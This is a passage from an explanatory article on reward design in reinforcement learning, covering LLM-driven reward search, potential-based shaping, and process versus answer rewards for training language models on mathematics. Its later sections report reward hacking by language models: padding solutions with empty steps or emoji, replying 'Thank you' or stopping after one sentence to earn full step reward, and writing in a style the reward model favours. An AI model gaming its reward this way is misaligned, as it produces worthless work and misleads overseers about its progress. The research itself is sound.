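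Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger experiment. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8, and the two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). This fits the definition of r*, which depends on the agent.

Ninety-seven per cent of participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the objective alone. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 of the participants' rewards, the objective itself worked best for both PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm. The thirst penalty that helped in 2009 therefore suited that Q-learning agent, but it doesn't help every algorithm on the same grid. Booth and colleagues recommend that researchers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

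### Eureka

Language models that write code can automate this trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to design rewards for simulated robots. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs, each of which reports its components separately.
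3. PPO trains a policy on each program that runs, and the simulator scores the policy on the task's own measure, such as its success rate.
4. The best program goes back to GPT-4, with a summary of how its score and each reward component changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised programs. It may change the weights or formulas, or add new terms.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 programs. This is another instance of the optimal reward problem, where the agent is PPO, the set 𝓡 contains the reward programs GPT-4 can write, and F is the score in step 3.

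The rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83 per cent), with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. PPO's settings were tuned to suit the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Ma and colleagues used the experts' rewards as published, without a comparable search to improve them.

When GPT-4's feedback contained only the overall score, without the components, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than 32 written in a single round. In a separate demonstration, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen after first practising turning it to random positions. A policy trained on spinning from the start could not complete one cycle.

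Eureka builds each round on the best program from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Several systems from 2026 address this. *R^2E* (2026) keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards, and *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward components, because a model that rewrites a whole program can lose the parts that worked. It builds new rewards as weighted sums of these components and can undo a bad change. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides the task into subtasks, so each needs only a simple reward.

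### Fixing a faulty reward

Training hundreds of policies to find one reward takes a lot of compute. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat the problem as debugging and ask a language model for a reward at most four times. PPO trains an agent on each reward for 500 episodes. If the agent collects a lot of reward but rarely completes the task, the model receives a warning that the agent may be exploiting the reward. If the agent gets little reward and rarely succeeds, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak. The model then revises its reward program.

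The table gives average success rates on four grid tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, the key is hidden along a corridor. In LavaGap, the agent must cross a line of lava, and in FourRooms it must find a goal in one of four rooms.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Revised reward | Human-written reward |
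|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

One initial reward function for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the 1998 bicycle agent, and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*.

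Revision helped greatly on the first two tasks, but on LavaGap and FourRooms the agents did best with no shaping. The check for exploited rewards can also flag rewards that aren't being exploited. In a test with three runs per version, switching the check off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent.

The comparison between one attempt and several is also not quite fair, because the revision prompts included a list of common mistakes. When the prompts gave only the numerical results and an instruction to improve the reward, success fell to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. Restoring the list, but not the specific warnings, brought it back to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues then gave the list to models making a single attempt. They tested three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences between one attempt and revision was statistically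 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generating four rewards and keeping the best worked about as well as revision. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model about common mistakes in advance.

### Asking a model for a potential

A language model can also supply a potential function, whose errors cannot change the optimal policies if the program calculates the shaping reward correctly.

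The system in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* shows a small model pairs of camera images and asks which is closer to the goal. A neural network then learns a score for each image. If images i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that the model prefers i is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The program converts the scores into potentials between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1 and resets the potential to 0, so the final step always earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Without the 0.9 cap, the agent could be penalized for finishing the task. Because errors in the potential do less damage than errors in a reward, the system can use a small, cheap model.

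In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model break a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. In a test with three states, the optimal policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task's reward. They do not claim that the method speeds up learning. In a separate test of the planning on 20 grid tasks, the model's plans covered on average only 54.8 per cent of the subgoals in human-written plans.

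Their guarantee also has a gap, because the formula scores the states before and after each step against the same subgoal. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal with a score of 1, and its score on the next subgoal starts at 0. The program adds about 1 when the agent completes the first subgoal but subtracts 0 on the next step, so the agent keeps the difference. The potentials would cancel if the program scored the new state against the new subgoal.

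*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) bases a potential on how closely a camera image matches a written description of the goal. In images from successful attempts, the potential rose from one stage to the next 72 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that their reward sped up learning, but it also includes a bonus at every step for being near completion. With their default settings, a robot with a potential of 0.9 receives about 0.44 points per step, or about 44 points over 100 steps, even if it makes no further progress. The bonus is not potential-based, and it could encourage a robot to hover near the goal, like the arm that held on to its brick.

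### When the score is incomplete

An automated search can reject a reward that an agent exploits if the exploit lowers the score F. The agent that walked in circles for 0.02 points per step rarely completed the task, so any search based on success would discard its reward. But the search will select for an exploit that raises F.

Hungry–Thirsty avoids this problem because its designers decided that only hunger counts. Suppose the agent were a pet whose owner also wanted it not to be thirsty. A search that measured only hunger would still choose the same winning reward, even though that reward was only middling at preventing thirst and some of the rejected ones were much better. If F were one of the driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked, a search could select a reward precisely because it trained a car to drive recklessly.

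A search can also pick a reward because its training run was lucky. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, but chance variation in training makes their scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 18 points above the average. Ma and colleagues kept this luck from inflating their reported results by training new policies on the final reward. Retraining does not help when F leaves something out, because the new policies can exploit the same omission.

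Designers can add more measures to F. *EvoNav* (2026) does this for robot navigation, giving the language model several performance measures for each candidate reward. This approach protects only the qualities someone has thought to measure. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that adding terms to the training reward has its own risk, since each one gives the agent something new to exploit.

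*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that F can be hard to define and proposes a system that does not need it in advance. Language models design both the reward and the evaluation of the policies. This saves work, but an error in a model's interpretation of the task could appear in both the reward and the evaluation, and the search would not detect it.

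Learning the measure from data has a related weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can be accurate on the data used to test it and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. Training changes the agent's behaviour and can take it into situations that were rare in the data, where the learned reward is wrong.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their task scores may not match what people want. For a simulated humanoid, they therefore replaced the automatic summary in step 4 with written comments from a person who watched it run. They then showed 20 other people videos of the resulting gait and of one trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by the comments. It was more stable but slightly slower, so a search that scored only speed would have rejected it.

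## Language models solving mathematics: rewarding answers or steps

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can check a language model's answer against it. The stated objective, a correct final answer, can therefore serve directly as the training reward. But a solution may run to thousands of words, and the reward comes only at the end.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

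A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete solution. The model has already learned from a large body of text, so its first attempts are far from random.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions and a program rewarded the correct ones. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the solutions with each other. If solution i received reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

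Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes the tokens in a solution more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about the problem. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this happens with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 per cent of the time. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, so a group of failures could still teach the model where to put its answer.)

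A group of 16 successes is just as uninformative. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several later variants of GRPO, including DAPO, which replaces problems on which every attempt got the same result. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves.

As with the robot arms, whether training works depends a lot on how often the agent succeeds beforehand. R1-Zero began with 15.6 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, and reached 77.9 per cent. On a problem with a 15.6 per cent success rate, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one correct answer 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek had earlier tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

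### A score for every step

A *process reward model* is a second neural network that reads a partial solution and scores its latest step, typically between 0 and 1. An *outcome reward model* scores the solution as a whole. With step scores, a solution that goes wrong in its last line should receive more reward than one that goes wrong in its first.

Training such a network requires many labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues generated the labels automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled its last step correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

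They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step could earn up to 1 more. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a standard test of competition problems, when the model always chose its most probable next token. *Clip* and *Delta* are two corrections explained below.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
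| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Answers and outcome model | 30.57% |
| Answers and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Answers and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answers and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answers and step scores with both | 31.44% |

The outcome model made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the program already checks. In the first of five passes through the training problems, raw step scores cut accuracy to less than half that of the untrained model, and accuracy fell further after that.

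One of the model's solutions shows the cause. The model had to find the tenth term of a sequence, and it began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were just a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the return, which reached 146.42. Since a step can earn at most 1 point and a correct answer 5, the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

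At 0.12 points each, 42 empty steps earn more points than a correct answer. The same fault made the bicycle ride in circles. The labelling method may have contributed, because an empty step leaves a problem as solvable as before, so the method tends to label it correct.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Let sₖ be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

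rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

A good step now earns nothing and a poor one loses points, so the model cannot gain by adding steps.

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, with r₍K₋₁₎ = s₍K₋₁₎ and r_K = 0

The last step receives no process reward because the check on the final answer already covers it.

The example in the table is a solution whose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, with η set to 0.7. The last row shows potential-based shaping for comparison, assuming the problem has a score of 0.5 before any step.

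| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential-based | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Now add 100 empty steps that score 0.12 each. The raw total rises by 12 and the Clip total falls by 58. The Delta total stays at 0.9, because the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the score of the first step:

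(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s₍K₋₂₎ − s₍K₋₁₎) + s₍K₋₁₎ = s₁

With Delta, step 2 earns an individual reward of 0.4 largely because step 3 is bad. This doesn't distort training, because PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, which equals the step's own score by the same cancellation. Step 2 is credited with 0.8 and step 3 with 0.4. When Clip is applied first, the credits are 0, 0, −0.3, 0 and 0, so only the faulty third step is penalized.

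Gao and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with both corrections. Compared with rewarding answers alone, accuracy on MATH rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points for five of them and fell by 0.4 for the sixth. Differences this small could be chance on a test of 5,000 problems. When the models sampled their tokens at random, all six scored higher than with answer rewards alone, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The corrections stopped the collapse, but the step scores then added little to what the models learned from answers.

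### How Delta differs from a potential

Delta and potential-based shaping both use the difference between neighbouring scores, so the total cannot grow with the number of steps. Potential-based shaping subtracts the old score from the new one. With no discounting and a final potential of 0, its total is minus the score of the problem before any steps are written, which the model cannot influence. Delta subtracts the new score from the old one, so its total is the score of the first step, which the model can influence because it writes that step.

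The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover Delta. Suppose one opening step scores 0.95 and leads to a correct answer 70 per cent of the time, while another scores 0.5 and leads to one 78 per cent of the time. If a correct answer earns 5 points, the expected reward is 0.95 + 3.5 = 4.45 for the first step and 0.5 + 3.9 = 4.4 for the second, so the reward favours the step that succeeds less often. The same can happen at later steps, because PPO credits each of them with its own score.

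*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping, with the same guarantee. This is true only if the program rewards the change in score and sets the final potential to 0. Using the raw scores as rewards, as in the run that produced the empty steps, does not provide that guarantee.

A true potential would also have no effect under GRPO if the program added up the rewards for each solution. All 16 attempts start from the same problem, so shaping would change their totals by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean. A potential can help only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

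### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's reasoning without a neural reward model for either steps or outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for rejecting process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. A learned judge is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to close loopholes takes computation and complicates the system. DeepSeek adds that its failure with the method does not show that the method cannot work.

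DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas about good reasoning might keep the model from finding better methods. Sutton and Barto similarly advise rewarding what an agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it. During training, R1-Zero began to check its work and try alternative approaches more often, although the reward did not target either behavior.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but readers prefer text in one language, so the reward specifies part of the task, as the torque penalty does for a running robot.

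### The worst step and the average step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the usual practice of summing step scores. They instead give each step the lowest score from that step onward, except that steps after the lowest-scoring one get 0. In the five-step example, the first three steps would each receive 0.4 and the last two 0. Adding a step can then lower the return but cannot raise it.

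When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, but it stayed stable for more than 200 when they used the minimum step score instead. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the best saved version of each model. For the combined reward, only a tenth of the training problems came with answers.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Both |
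|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step rewards also reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent of the updates, the kind of speedup hoped for from a dense reward. The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of 40 problems. Without that test, the gain is 0.6 points, while the gains for the other two models remain above 3 points.

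Training on step scores alone still failed eventually. After 270 updates, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without using the steps that follow, so it gave these harmless replies high scores even though no solution came after them. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw the same failure sooner. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only step scores. When the reward was the lowest step score, the model learned within 100 updates to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This earned a perfect reward of 1.0 with 0 per cent accuracy. They also used a different process reward model, which estimates the chance of success, and took its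 score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward, so the model had partly learned to write in a style that scores well.

These problems were very hard for such a small model, and rewarding answers alone might have taught it little. But the model would have earned no reward for giving up.

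Averaging the scores also stops the reward from growing with length, but a model can raise the average by padding. Adding ten copies of a step that scores 0.9 would lift the average in the five-step example from 0.68 to 0.83. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages step rewards to limit hacking while the reward model itself is being trained. The reward model learns to score expert solutions above those of the model that is learning to solve the problems, and training alternates between the two models. The method needs no step labels, and the paper reports that the reward model gives a useful early signal on hard problems.

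### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Liu and colleagues point out that some step labels record whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that a solution will succeed from there. The second kind makes it possible to reward progress. If 2 of 8 continuations started before a step succeed, and 6 of 8 started after it do, the step has raised the estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75 and earns a reward of 0.5. An empty step leaves the estimate about the same and earns almost no reward.

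This is a potential-based reward whose potential is the model's current chance of success, which is close to the ideal potential of the earlier sections. However, it takes a lot of computation, because a 20-step solution needs 160 continuations, eight for each step. On a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, all eight continuations from the start will fail 92 per cent of the time, so the measured progress will usually be zero unless a stronger model writes the continuations.

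Another method, PRIME, learns step rewards from final answers. It trains a reward model to use the contributions of a solution's tokens to predict whether the whole solution is correct, then uses those contributions as rewards. Wu and colleagues object that this works only under strict assumptions about the reward and the model. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 per cent on the five tests, about the same as their model trained on answers alone.

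### Rewards and penalties for length

Penalizing each step may not stop a model from padding its solutions. Gao and colleagues tested such a penalty on artificial solutions with repeated or meaningless steps, and the padded version could still have a higher return than the original. The penalty has to exceed the reward for an empty step, but a penalty that large also discourages useful steps that score poorly.

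Cheng and colleagues accidentally caused the opposite fault. One way of calculating the average reward used for comparison disadvantaged solutions with many steps, so the model learned to write each solution as a single very long step.

With GRPO, even a small length penalty can also strongly encourage a model to give up sooner on hard problems. Suppose each token reduces the reward by 0.0001, and half the attempts at a problem use 1,000 tokens and half use 2,000. If all of them fail, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After GRPO normalizes the rewards, the short failures get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. The car that learned to stop pushing before it had ever reached the flag failed in the same way.

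The algorithm itself can also favour length. GRPO usually divides a solution's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100. R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands with no reward for length. DeepSeek attributes this to the model learning to spend more time on reasoning. The rise in accuracy supports that explanation, but length alone is not evidence of better reasoning.

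### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Checking only the answer also rewards lucky guesses. If a model guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, about 4 of its 16 attempts will be right. Each correct guess then has an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers on science tests by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. The paper conjectures that rewarding final answers encourages this, because guessing is better than giving up and the reward is the same whether a correct answer was guessed or derived. It does not claim to have shown the cause, and recommends that training also penalise bad methods.

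One compromise is to reward good steps only when the final answer is correct. *H²R* (2026) uses this rule and reports that removing it lowered accuracy from 45.65 to 39.13 per cent. (These figures are consistent with a test of 46 problems, which would make the difference three problems.) Without the rule, 34.2 per cent of wrong responses received high step scores. The rule allows a correct answer reached by sound steps to receive more reward than one reached by luck, but it gives up the original advantage of step rewards, because when all 16 attempts fail, they all receive zero again.

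The best case for step rewards comes from a study that scored steps with a program instead of a learned judge. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. The program compared each of the model's calculations with the worked solution and rewarded the share that matched, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution. Accuracy reached 63.73 per cent with this reward and 53.75 per cent when only the final answer was rewarded. Three mixtures of the two rewards gave accuracies between 49.30 and 61.10 per cent.

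However, the model's reasoning got worse when it was trained only on steps or only on answers. On a sample of 45 problems, 56 per cent of its solutions were logically valid before this training, compared with 40 per cent after training only on answers and 22 per cent after training only on steps. The steps-only model tended to write long solutions that contradicted themselves, even though each calculation matched. A mixture of nine parts step reward to one part answer reward did best, with 60 per cent of solutions valid, slightly above the original 56 per cent.
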